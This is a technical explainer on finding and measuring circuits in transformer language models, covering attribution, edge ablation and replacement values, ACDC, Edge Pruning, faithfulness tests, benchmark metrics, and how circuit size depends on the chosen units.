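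Attribution can also overstate what an edge does on its own. Suppose two edges each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. Each edge gets half the attribution, but the output is 0 when only one of them carries 1.

Adding scores across the whole graph also counts effects more than once. If an effect of 2 passes through four edges in a row and every step is linear, each edge scores 2 and the total is 8. The top 1% of edges can therefore have 80% of the attribution without producing 80% of the behaviour.

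A circuit can contain most of a known circuit's components and still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues used plain attribution to find circuits, and the smallest one that contained at least 90% of the components in Wang and colleagues' Mary and John circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

Edges with high attribution scores are worth testing, but a low score is weak evidence that an edge doesn't matter. Zhang and Wang found that one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest effect on the Mary and John task by exact patching but ranked 27th by attribution. Keeping only the top 20 heads by attribution would have excluded it. Leaving out components that matter can make a computation look more localised than it is.

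Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution to discard most edges and then searching the rest with exact patching. In the docstring model, this recovered the known circuit better than attribution alone. Researchers test whether the edges kept by the search are sufficient as a group by ablating the other edges.

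## How does edge ablation produce a circuit, and how far does the replacement value matter?

Edge ablation gives every edge in a model's graph a gate, z, which is 1 if the researcher keeps the edge and 0 if the researcher cuts it. As Senthil Kumar writes it, the input to reader r is

x_r = Σ [z·a + (1 − z)·ã]

The sum runs over all writers upstream of r. A kept edge (z = 1) carries the writer's output, a, and a cut edge carries a replacement value, ã. The circuit consists of the kept edges.

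Cutting an edge changes one reader's input without changing the writer's other edges, so each reader needs its own version of the residual stream. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) therefore store every writer's output and add up the gated values separately for each reader, which uses more memory.

### Zero, mean, corrupted and optimal values

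Suppose a reader in the Mary and John task gets two contributions along one direction. Writer A identifies the right name, sending 2 for Mary and −2 for John. Writer B signals that the next word should be a name, so it sends 1 on every prompt in the task. On the Mary prompt, the reader's input is 3. Cutting one of the edges changes it to:

| Replacement value | After cutting A's edge | After cutting B's edge |
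|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 2 |
| Value on the corrupted (John) prompt | −1 | 3 |
| Mean over the task's prompts, half of them Mary | 1 | 3 |
| Mean over ordinary text, where A averages 0 and B averages 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 |

Zero ablation removes everything the edge carries, including signals that are the same on every prompt, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the components that make the model output a name at all. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be a component's neutral state. Performance may therefore drop because the later layers got an unfamiliar input, rather than because they needed the missing information.

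Using the corrupted value removes only what differs between the two prompts, so it tests which edges carry that difference. B's edge looks useless under this test. The corrupted value also adds evidence for the wrong answer, so cutting A's edge takes the input past zero to −1.

Replacing an edge's value with its mean removes whatever varies across the averaged prompts, without favouring one particular answer. Whether B's edge matters depends on which prompts are averaged. Gao and colleagues used means over the model's training data and report that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. They also found mean ablation much easier to satisfy than part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs. If the explanation is right, these swaps should leave the output unchanged. One problem with a mean is that it may never occur naturally,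 as in the example, where A never sends 0.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed using gradient descent to find the constant replacement value that keeps the ablated model's output as close as possible to the full model's. They argue that a replacement can do harm by deleting information about the prompt and by "spoofing" later layers with misleading information. Choosing the least harmful constant keeps spoofing to a minimum.

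On average, the best constant raises the loss no more than any other replacement that does not depend on the prompt. For example, if three possible constants would raise the loss by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, picking one at random would raise it by 0.5 on average, while the best constant would raise it by 0.2.

For the median component in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, and 18% as much as substituting values from a random prompt in the task. Most of the damage under those three methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component. Optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as substituting values from corrupted prompts that change only the names.

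An optimal constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about whether the answer is Mary or John. It can still supply anything the answers have in common, such as B's signal. As with a mean over the task's prompts, the resulting circuit tends to exclude the components that recognise the task.

### Three ways to choose the gates

With 32,491 edges, GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 possible circuits, so every search method takes shortcuts.

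Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which tests the edges one by one:

1. Open every gate and choose a threshold τ.
2. Start at the logits and work backwards through the readers.
3. For each edge into a reader, cut the edge and measure how much further the output probabilities move from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
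4. If the increase is below τ, leave the edge cut. Otherwise, restore it.

In an early result, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small as the circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The threshold limits the damage from each cut, but the damage accumulates over many cuts. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) ran ACDC on a task in which models repeat a token from earlier in a random sequence. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, they used a threshold of 0.00025, and the finished circuit had a KL divergence of 0.29, more than 1,000 times the threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold by a factor of about 2.5 changed the size of their circuits by a factor of two to three.

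The metric affects which edges stay in the circuit. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference on the Mary and John task, ACDC missed the negative name movers, because cutting heads that lower the right name's logit doesn't reduce the logit difference. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds. The order of testing can matter too. If either of two edges can carry a signal alone, ACDC cuts the one it tests first and then has to keep the other.

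According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), testing every edge directly is practical for GPT-2 but not for larger models with about a million edges. The fastest alternative on small datasets is to keep the edges with the highest attribution scores. But these scores rate edges individually, and the top edges may not form a connected circuit. In the four larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy. The same number of top-scoring edges, ranked with integrated gradients, kept 2% to 15%. This ranking needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC to reach about half the full model's accuracy.

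Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, trains all the gates together. During training a gate can take any value between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0.7 passes on 70% of the clean value and 30% of the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts the gates, but not the model's weights, to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes down the number of open gates.

The method draws each gate's value from a distribution that runs from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips it to between 0 and 1 to stop gates from settling at intermediate values. Many draws therefore land exactly on 0 or 1, and training changes the probability of each. Each writer also has its own gate, which can close all the writer's outgoing edges at once. Without these extra gates, the search had trouble finding very small circuits. At the end, the researchers round every gate to 0 or 1.

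Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on a version of the Mary and John task with 30 sentence templates. Each method cut about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges, and a lower KL divergence is better:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| Top attribution scores (plain gradients) | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
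| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's time barely grows because the researchers fixed the number of training steps. On this task, it matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit while using 2.65 times fewer edges, leaving 1.2% of the graph instead of 3.2%. With a single template, its advantage appeared mainly in very small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges separately works well enough on simple tasks. Learning the gates together can also keep edges that matter only in combination.

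Li and Janson also learned gates by gradient descent, with a different sampling scheme. On the Mary and John task, they found a circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable KL divergence.

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The circuit was right 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. Despite their similar accuracy, the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the problems. The experiment used 32 H100 GPUs.

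A flexible search can also find a circuit in a network that doesn't have one. Conmy and colleagues tested their methods on "reset" networks, which lacked the trained model's ability to do induction. An older method that learns gates for whole components could still reduce the KL divergence in these networks, especially with zero ablation.

### Six choices in a faithfulness test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that researchers must make when testing a circuit they have found. They compared seven earlier studies, no two of which had made the same six choices.

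| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the Mary and John circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Components, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Components |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or a value from another prompt | Mean over prompts with three unrelated names |
| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or give each component specific positions | Specific positions |
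| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Where to intervene | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

The last two choices can make similar-looking tests differ. One test damages everything outside the circuit in a clean run, and the other restores the circuit's activations in a corrupted run. In both, the circuit passes if the model gives the right answer. But restored activations can also affect the output through components outside the circuit, so a circuit may pass the second test partly because of those components.

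Miller and colleagues then retested three published circuits. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87% for the Mary and John circuit, meaning that its average logit difference was 87% of the full model's. Unlike the benchmark formula of Mueller and colleagues, this ratio doesn't subtract the score of a fully ablated model. The circuit in the earlier example recovered 80% by the benchmark formula but would score 2.3 / 3.5 = 66% by this ratio.

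Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of particular connections, or edges, between heads, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This leaves open every edge between the remaining heads, including edges the circuit is supposed to lack. For example, a chain of five heads in successive layers has four edges, but ablating all the other heads leaves ten edges among the five. In the Mary and John circuit, the previous-token heads are supposed to feed the induction heads, but in this test they can also feed the name movers directly.

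When Miller and colleagues cut every edge outside the circuit, faithfulness rose substantially. In the test that specified token positions, which best matches the hypothesis, median faithfulness was well over 100%. Cutting more edges can raise faithfulness only if those edges, on balance, were reducing the correct name's lead. The extra edges left in the component-level test had therefore brought the logit difference closer to the full model's.

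In other circuits, extra edges inflate the score by supplying the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the set of edges that ACDC kept under all five of their prompt conditions. Running the same components without ablating any of their outgoing edges raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. In the larger model, most of the apparent performance therefore came from edges outside the set.

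A position-specific test ablates a head at every token position except those where the circuit gives it a role. On the Mary and John circuit, scores were lower when the test ignored positions, which suggests that the heads' activity at other positions reduces the model's preference for the right name.

Positions had the opposite effect on a circuit that completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had specified positions for the circuit but had not used them in their test. When Miller and colleagues tested it with those positions, the scores fell sharply, apparently because the circuit's heads were also needed at positions it left out.

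Mean ablation gave higher scores than corrupted values on the Mary and John circuit, but the difference was statistically clear only when ablating components. One likely reason is that a single corrupted prompt adds signals about three particular names, and averaging over many prompts largely removes them. Consistent with this, faithfulness under mean ablation rose steadily with the number of prompts in the mean.

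When the test ablated edges, the docstring circuit also scored much higher with mean replacement values than with values from a corrupted prompt. The reason for the difference was clearest in a Pythia-2.8B circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With the whole model ablated, mean values gave about 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Corrupted values gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and so supplies a wrong answer. The circuit itself also scored 0% with corrupted values. Miller and colleagues note that this result doesn't contradict the original researchers, who wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

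The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the ratio of averages is 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. On their circuit, averaging the prompts' percentages gave a substantially higher figure, partly because a prompt on which the full model has almost no preference can produce an enormous percentage, in some cases tens of thousands of percent.

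The spread across prompts matters more than the choice between the two averages. Even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can match the full model on average by doing better than it on some prompts and worse on others.

### When the replacement changes the right answer

These retests kept the circuits fixed and changed the score, but the replacement value can also change which circuit is correct. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr had compiled from explicit instructions, so they knew its algorithm exactly. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One attention head gets only position information from the input, which is the same for every prompt of a given length.

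The smallest circuit has to include the edge that carries position information if ablation sets its value to zero, because that destroys the information. If ablation uses a corrupted value instead, nothing changes, and the smallest circuit leaves the edge out. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with corrupted values, and ACDC appeared to do badly. When Miller and colleagues used corrupted values for both, ACDC and two other methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define an optimal circuit.

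Trained models show similar effects. Bayat Makou and colleagues used corrupted values to find circuits with ACDC. When tested with corrupted values, these circuits were 88% to 96% accurate in the four larger models, but under zero ablation their accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the backup heads in the Mary and John task by ablating one head at a time. This method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 60% of the time with zeros and 75% with means. A method that ablates heads in combination did so 94% to 97% of the time under all four replacements tested, so sensitivity to the replacement value depends partly on the search method.

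Li and Janson found that the replacement also affects how good a hand-built circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as Wang and colleagues' hand-built one had a 29% lower loss. Under the other replacements, learned circuits with fewer edges had losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because the hand-built circuit probably contains the important parts, having come from careful study of the mechanism. That is reasonable, but it assumes that the hand-built circuit is nearly right, which such a test is partly meant to establish.

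### Separate gates for each token position

The gate equation usually gives an edge one gate for all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can hide important edges and promote unimportant ones. Positive and negative scores can cancel across positions, just as they can across prompts. Even if all scores are positive, an edge that scores 10 at one position ranks below an edge that scores 1 at each of 12 positions.

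On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, preventing this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of by their total, changed 17.5%. Using different samples of the data changed less than 4%.

One method gives each position its own copy of every component and edge. It also adds edges between positions, because attention heads move information from one token to another. To score an edge between positions, the method corrupts one key, value or query, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient.

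Prompts of different lengths need a further step, since the fifth token may be a verb in one prompt and a name in another. Haklay and colleagues divide the prompts into labelled spans that always come in the same order. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject span in a sentence about how long something lasted. A language model can write and apply these labels, and it did better when the researchers gave it information about which tokens most affected the studied model's output. With that information, it separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two in the year task, as human researchers had. Without it, the model put all four digits in one span, and the smaller circuits were less faithful.

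On the year task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. They were also smaller on the Mary and John task and on a test of gender bias in Llama 3 8B. But these totals count the same connection separately at each position. An edge kept at all 12 positions of a prompt adds 12 to the total, whereas it would add 1 to ACDC's count for GPT-2.

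### What an edge count has to come with

An edge count means little without the replacement value, the metric, the prompts and the amount of performance loss the researcher allowed. Senthil Kumar, for example, selects the smallest circuit whose accuracy on validation prompts is within 5 percentage points of the full graph's. A prompt counts as correct if the right answer's logit is higher than those of a fixed list of alternatives. A circuit can pass this test even if its output probabilities differ considerably from the full model's, so a limit on KL divergence could require many more edges.

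A report of a circuit's size should therefore state:

- **The graph:** which components it contains, whether it separates queries, keys, values and token positions, and how many edges it has in total.
- **The cuts:** whether the test ablated edges or whole components, and at which positions.
- **The replacement value:** including which prompts supplied it.
- **The prompts:** which ones the researchers used to choose the gates, and which they held back for testing.
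- **The metric:** how they averaged it, and how much it varied between prompts.
- **The tolerance:** the threshold or allowed loss that stopped the search, and the score the finished circuit reached.

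## What number states the size of a circuit, and in what units?

Two researchers who use the same graph, cuts, prompts and metric can still report very different sizes for the same circuit. They may use different rules to turn the measured effects into a number, or count different units, such as heads, neurons or learned features.

### Counting up to a threshold

Researchers usually rank the components or edges, add them starting with the highest-ranked, and stop when the set reaches a stated share of the full model's behaviour. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, ranked edges by integrated gradients and replaced the values carried by edges outside the set with corrupted ones. The smallest set that reached 85% faithfulness contained 5.2% of the edges in one model and 3.3% in another, averaged over five random seeds.

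This rule tests the kept edges together, so it needs new runs for every size the researcher tries. A version that needs no new runs adds up the individual effects and counts how many of the largest ones make up, say, 90% of the total. However, the total is ambiguous when some effects are negative. In an earlier example, four edges contributed +5, −4, +3 and −1 to a logit difference of 3. The first edge alone exceeds 90% of the net total, 3. Reaching 90% takes two edges if the total includes only the positive effects (8), and three if it is the sum of absolute values (13).

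In a real model these totals can give counts hundreds of times apart. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and split it into 46,080 components, each a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. For 115 predictions, Oskin calculated how much each component added to the predicted token's logit, then tested removals at the position where the model makes the prediction. The medians were:

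| Rule | Components |
|---|---|
| Largest contributors that reach 90% of the net total | 53 |
| Largest contributors that reach 90% of the positive total | 11,974 |
| Largest contributors that reach 90% of the absolute total | 23,971 |
| Fewest top contributors whose removal changes the predicted token | 13 |
| Smallest set found that still produces the token with the rest of that position zeroed | 8 |

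Oskin prefers the net total, arguing that the opposing contributions are mostly a by-product of carrying and organising the residual stream. Removing the largest contributors changed the prediction far more often than removing the same number at random, so the net count does identify components that matter. But "53 components carry 90% of the prediction" can mislead, because those components supply only about 4% of the positive contributions to the token. The negative contributions were typically about 20 times the net total, so the positive ones must have been about 21 times the net total, of which the 53 components supply 0.9 times. While the negative contributions are present, the other positive contributions also matter because they offset them.

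The count of 8 depends on where the search stops. Oskin zeroed components only at the last position, so attention channels in the set could still use values that the full model had computed at earlier positions. In twelve models from other developers, tracing a prediction's sources all the way back gave a total of 1% to 3% of the model. Confident predictions also needed fewer components, and Oskin used only predictions with a probability of at least 0.3.

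### The participation ratio

The participation ratio summarises a list of effects without a threshold:

participation ratio = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)² / (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

The ratio is 1 if one component has all the effect and n if n components have equal effects, so researchers read it as an effective number of contributors. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces the formula to a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean and uses it to measure how varied language models' answers are.

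Two very different computations can have almost the same ratio. Suppose ten components each have an effect of 10. The total is 100, the squares add up to 1,000, and the ratio is 100²/1,000 = 10. Now suppose one component has an effect of 30 and seventy others have an effect of 1 each. The total is again 100, the squares add up to 900 + 70 = 970, and the ratio is 100²/970, or about 10.3.

| | Ten effects of 10 | One effect of 30, seventy of 1 |
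|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 10 | 10.3 |
| Contributors needed for 30% of the total | 3 | 1 |
| Contributors needed for 50% | 5 | 21 |
| Contributors needed for 90% | 9 | 61 |
| Effective number from entropy | 10 | 36 |

The participation ratio squares each effect, so the seventy small effects contribute only 7% of the sum of squares even though they make up 70% of the total. Splitting them into seven hundred effects of 0.1 raises the ratio only to 11.0, but it raises the number of contributors needed for 90% of the total from 61 to 601. If one component has a share p of the total, the ratio can't exceed 1/p², however finely the rest is divided. A low ratio therefore shows that some components have much larger effects than the rest, but not that the rest are dispensable.

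A threshold count has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show that one of the 61 contributors is thirty times as large as each of the others. The choice of threshold also changes which of the two examples looks more localised. The second looks more localised than the first at 30% and much less localised at 50%.

The last row of the table uses entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread across components. If pᵢ is component i's share of the total, the effective number of components is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). For the second example this gives 36, between the other two answers. *Artificial Hivemind* compares the participation ratio with an entropy-based measure and notes that entropy is more sensitive to a long tail of small values.

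This formula can also fail when some effects are negative. For four edges with effects of +5, −4, +3 and −1, it gives 9/51, or 0.18 contributors, which is meaningless. Using absolute values gives 169/51, or 3.3 contributors.

### When the effects do not add

The participation ratio and the threshold count are both calculated from separately measured effects, so they can mislead if the components interact. Suppose ten components each add 1 to a signal, and the output equals the signal up to a maximum of 3. Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run gives ten effects of 1. The participation ratio is then 10, and the threshold count is 9 if the threshold is 90% of the total effect. But any three components produce the full output. Removing one component at a time from a clean run gives ten effects of 0, which leaves the participation ratio undefined.

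Oskin found that removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors together lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. The remaining components changed their outputs and offset the rest of the expected drop. A circuit size calculated by adding effects is therefore a prediction about what happens when those components are removed together, and the researcher still has to test it by removing them.

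### Scoring the whole curve

The circuit track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues avoids choosing a single threshold. A method ranks a model's components or edges, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness f of the circuits it gives at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model. Two areas then summarise the curve:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

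Here k runs from 0 to 1, and Cₖ is the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges. The benchmark approximates each area by joining the ten points with straight lines. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower for circuits that match the full model. A method whose circuits had f = 1 at every size would get a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A method that left out components that work against the right answer might have f = 1.5 at every size, which would give it a better CPR of 1.5 but a worse CMD of 0.5.

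To compare circuits made of different units, Mueller and colleagues convert everything to edges. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping some of the dimensions of its output counts as keeping that fraction of each edge:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

The sum runs over the circuit's edges, each from a component u to a reader v. N_u is the set of dimensions in u's output, and N_C is the set of dimensions the circuit keeps, so each edge adds the fraction of u's output dimensions that the circuit keeps. For example, a component with 100 outgoing edges adds 100 to the sum if the circuit keeps all of it. It adds 25 if the circuit keeps all 100 edges but only 192 of the 768 output dimensions, and 3 if the circuit keeps only three edges, in full. Dividing the sum by the number of possible edges gives the circuit's size as a percentage.

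These are the CMD scores on the Mary and John task, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Plain attribution, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
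| Integrated gradients over activations, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned gates, edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | too much memory | too much memory |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Integrated gradients over inputs, the method of Hanna and colleagues, did best on both measures when averaged across all tasks. Circuits built from whole components did badly, largely because the counting rule includes all of a component's edges even if the circuit needs only one. A researcher who wants to know how many parts there are to study could reasonably count each component once, which might change the result.

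Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, but they also point out that it tests each edge separately, and those results may not predict what happens when many edges are cut together. They also trained a model to implement a known circuit. In that model, integrated gradients over activations ranked a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it 81% of the time. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than chance.

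### What the area leaves out

Later methods have scored higher. *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025), an entry in the BlackboxNLP competition, led on both measures by combining several attribution methods with learned gates. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then took first place with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method learns one score per edge. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, opens the gates of the highest-scoring edges up to roughly that size, and adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference, so a single ranking has to work at every size.

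A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' average f was about 5.6, so they favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. The method succeeded at finding the components that help, but the circuits describe the model poorly. Their CMD must be at least about 4.6, far worse than a random ranking's. The method can use any loss, so a researcher who wanted circuits that match the model could train for that instead.

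*Matryoshka Attribution* itself criticises CPR on two grounds: values of f far above 1 at some sizes can offset values below 1 at others, and the area depends almost entirely on large circuits. The interval from 20% to 100% of the edges accounts for 80% of the area, while everything up to 1% accounts for less than 1% of it. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because f rises from near 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

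Suppose method A reaches f = 1 with 0.1% of the edges and stays there, while method B has f = 0 up to 1% of the edges and f = 1 from 2% upwards. A's smallest circuit with f = 1 has one twentieth as many edges as B's, but their CPRs are close, at 0.999 for A and 0.985 for B.

*Matryoshka Attribution* proposes compactness, a measure that puts circuit size on a logarithmic scale. In place of f, it uses the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. If method B's circuits always give the wrong answer the higher logit up to 1% of the edges, and the right answer from 2% upwards, B scores 0.62 and A scores 1. This separates the two methods, and the share cannot exceed 1. But an edge that changes the logit difference without changing its sign adds nothing to the score. On this measure, integrated gradients came close to the new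 method and sometimes beat it, even though the gap in CPR was large.

### How much of the output must the circuit explain?

All these measures use only the difference between two logits. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how many edges are needed to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. It covers ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, run on about 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words each.

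Kervadec and colleagues count an edge separately for every pair of token positions it connects. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges on a 100-token prompt, and over 99% of them are attention edges. Exact patching is impractical at this scale, so they score each edge by the size of the vector it carries, relative to the other edges into the same point. Their method, s-Trace, starts from the last token in the last layer and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. It stops at a chosen size s and replaces everything outside the circuit with zero.

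They compared the output with the full model's using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The error fell steeply as the graph grew from 0.01% to 1% of the edges, then slowly. They also measured how many edges it took to recover a given part of the full distribution, starting from its most likely tokens:

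| Part of the output recovered | Share of edges needed |
|---|---|
| The most likely token | about 0.1% |
| 40% to 60% of the probability mass | about 1% |
| More than 60% | roughly ten times as many again |

Beyond the first 10% of the probability mass, each step of equal size multiplied the number of edges by about the same factor. The circuit was never complete. Most of the later additions came from attention heads in the later layers, and each changed the output only slightly.

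The same model on the same passage can have a circuit of 0.1% or 10% of its edges, depending on whether the researcher wants it to reproduce the model's top token or most of its output distribution. Neither is small in absolute terms, since on a 100-token prompt, 0.1% of 5 million edges is about 5,000.

The size also varied between passages. Models needed more edges when they were less certain of the next token, although the correlation was weak, averaging 0.22. They needed fewer when the predicted token was a common word, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. A circuit size measured on easy prompts may not hold for harder ones.

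These figures are upper bounds, because a better search might find smaller graphs. A large vector can point in a direction that later layers ignore, and replacing values with zeros may disturb those layers more than other replacements would. These problems could change the percentages substantially, but they don't easily explain why the required size keeps growing as more of the output must be recovered.

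### Neurons or MLP outputs

The choice of unit can change a circuit's size even more than the choice of rule. Arora and colleagues compared several units for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the units with the highest attribution scores and replaced the rest with their means.

An MLP has two natural sets of units, its activations (the values of its neurons) and the coordinates of its output (the vector it adds to the residual stream). With integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, even though both describe the same layers.

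Arora and colleagues think the reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. Output coordinates have no similar pressure to align with features. A neuron that fires adds a fixed vector to the stream, generally with non-zero values in most of the 4,096 coordinates. A circuit of output coordinates therefore has to include a large share of them to preserve that neuron's contribution, and each included coordinate also contains the contributions of every other neuron.

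Ranking neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients gave a circuit of about 200 neurons with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Near-perfect completeness means that ablating those neurons removed almost all of the behaviour. A neuron that is in the circuit at two token positions counts as two neurons.

Counting connections gives a much larger number. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 edges between neurons to pass 80% faithfulness. The circuit for the same behaviour in the same model can therefore be reported as about 200 neurons or about 100,000 edges. In the benchmark, circuits looked smaller when counted in edges than in whole components, but here the edges far outnumber the neurons they connect.

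### Neurons or dictionary features

Many researchers build circuits from learned features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were somewhat smaller than neuron circuits under integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared under RelP. The feature counts also slightly understate the circuits' size. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly, and the comparison let a circuit include the leftover error as a single unit, even though that error is an entire vector and nobody knows what it represents.

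A transcoder is a dictionary related to the sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing an activation, it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output with a few active features. Each feature reads the input along an encoder direction and writes to the output along a decoder direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with the original MLP restricted to its most active neurons, typically around 50 per token. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two features.

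Across 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features closely matched single neurons in both directions. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these features made up 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37% in the largest, but accounted for 58% and 83% of the activity. A circuit made of transcoder features may therefore consist largely of neurons relabelled as features.

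The remaining features were less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two transcoders with about a million features each shared only about 22,000, roughly half of which were neuron features. If most of a dictionary changes between training runs, a circuit's size in dictionary features may partly depend on the run.

When used to replace an MLP layer, the reduced set of neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce does not affect the model's behaviour. The neurons gave better predictions only after the researchers trained an extra matrix to correct their combined output, and without it they were a poor replacement for the layer. The count of 50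 neurons does not include the matrix's contribution.

Transcoders were also much better than neurons at detecting specific word pairs. For 76% of the 1,500 pairs tested, the chosen transcoder feature responded most strongly to text that contained the pair, compared with close to 0% for neurons.

### Units that cut across heads

Attention heads raise the same problem in two forms, because one function can span several heads and one head can contain several functions.

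The learned pieces that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* finds to span several heads come from rewriting each weight matrix W as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads its input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The subcomponents are trained so that only a few matter on any given input. The others must be removable in any combination, including those an adversarial search picks as most damaging. The study decomposes a small four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One subcomponent can span several heads, so a function that a researcher would count as five heads could count as one or two subcomponents.

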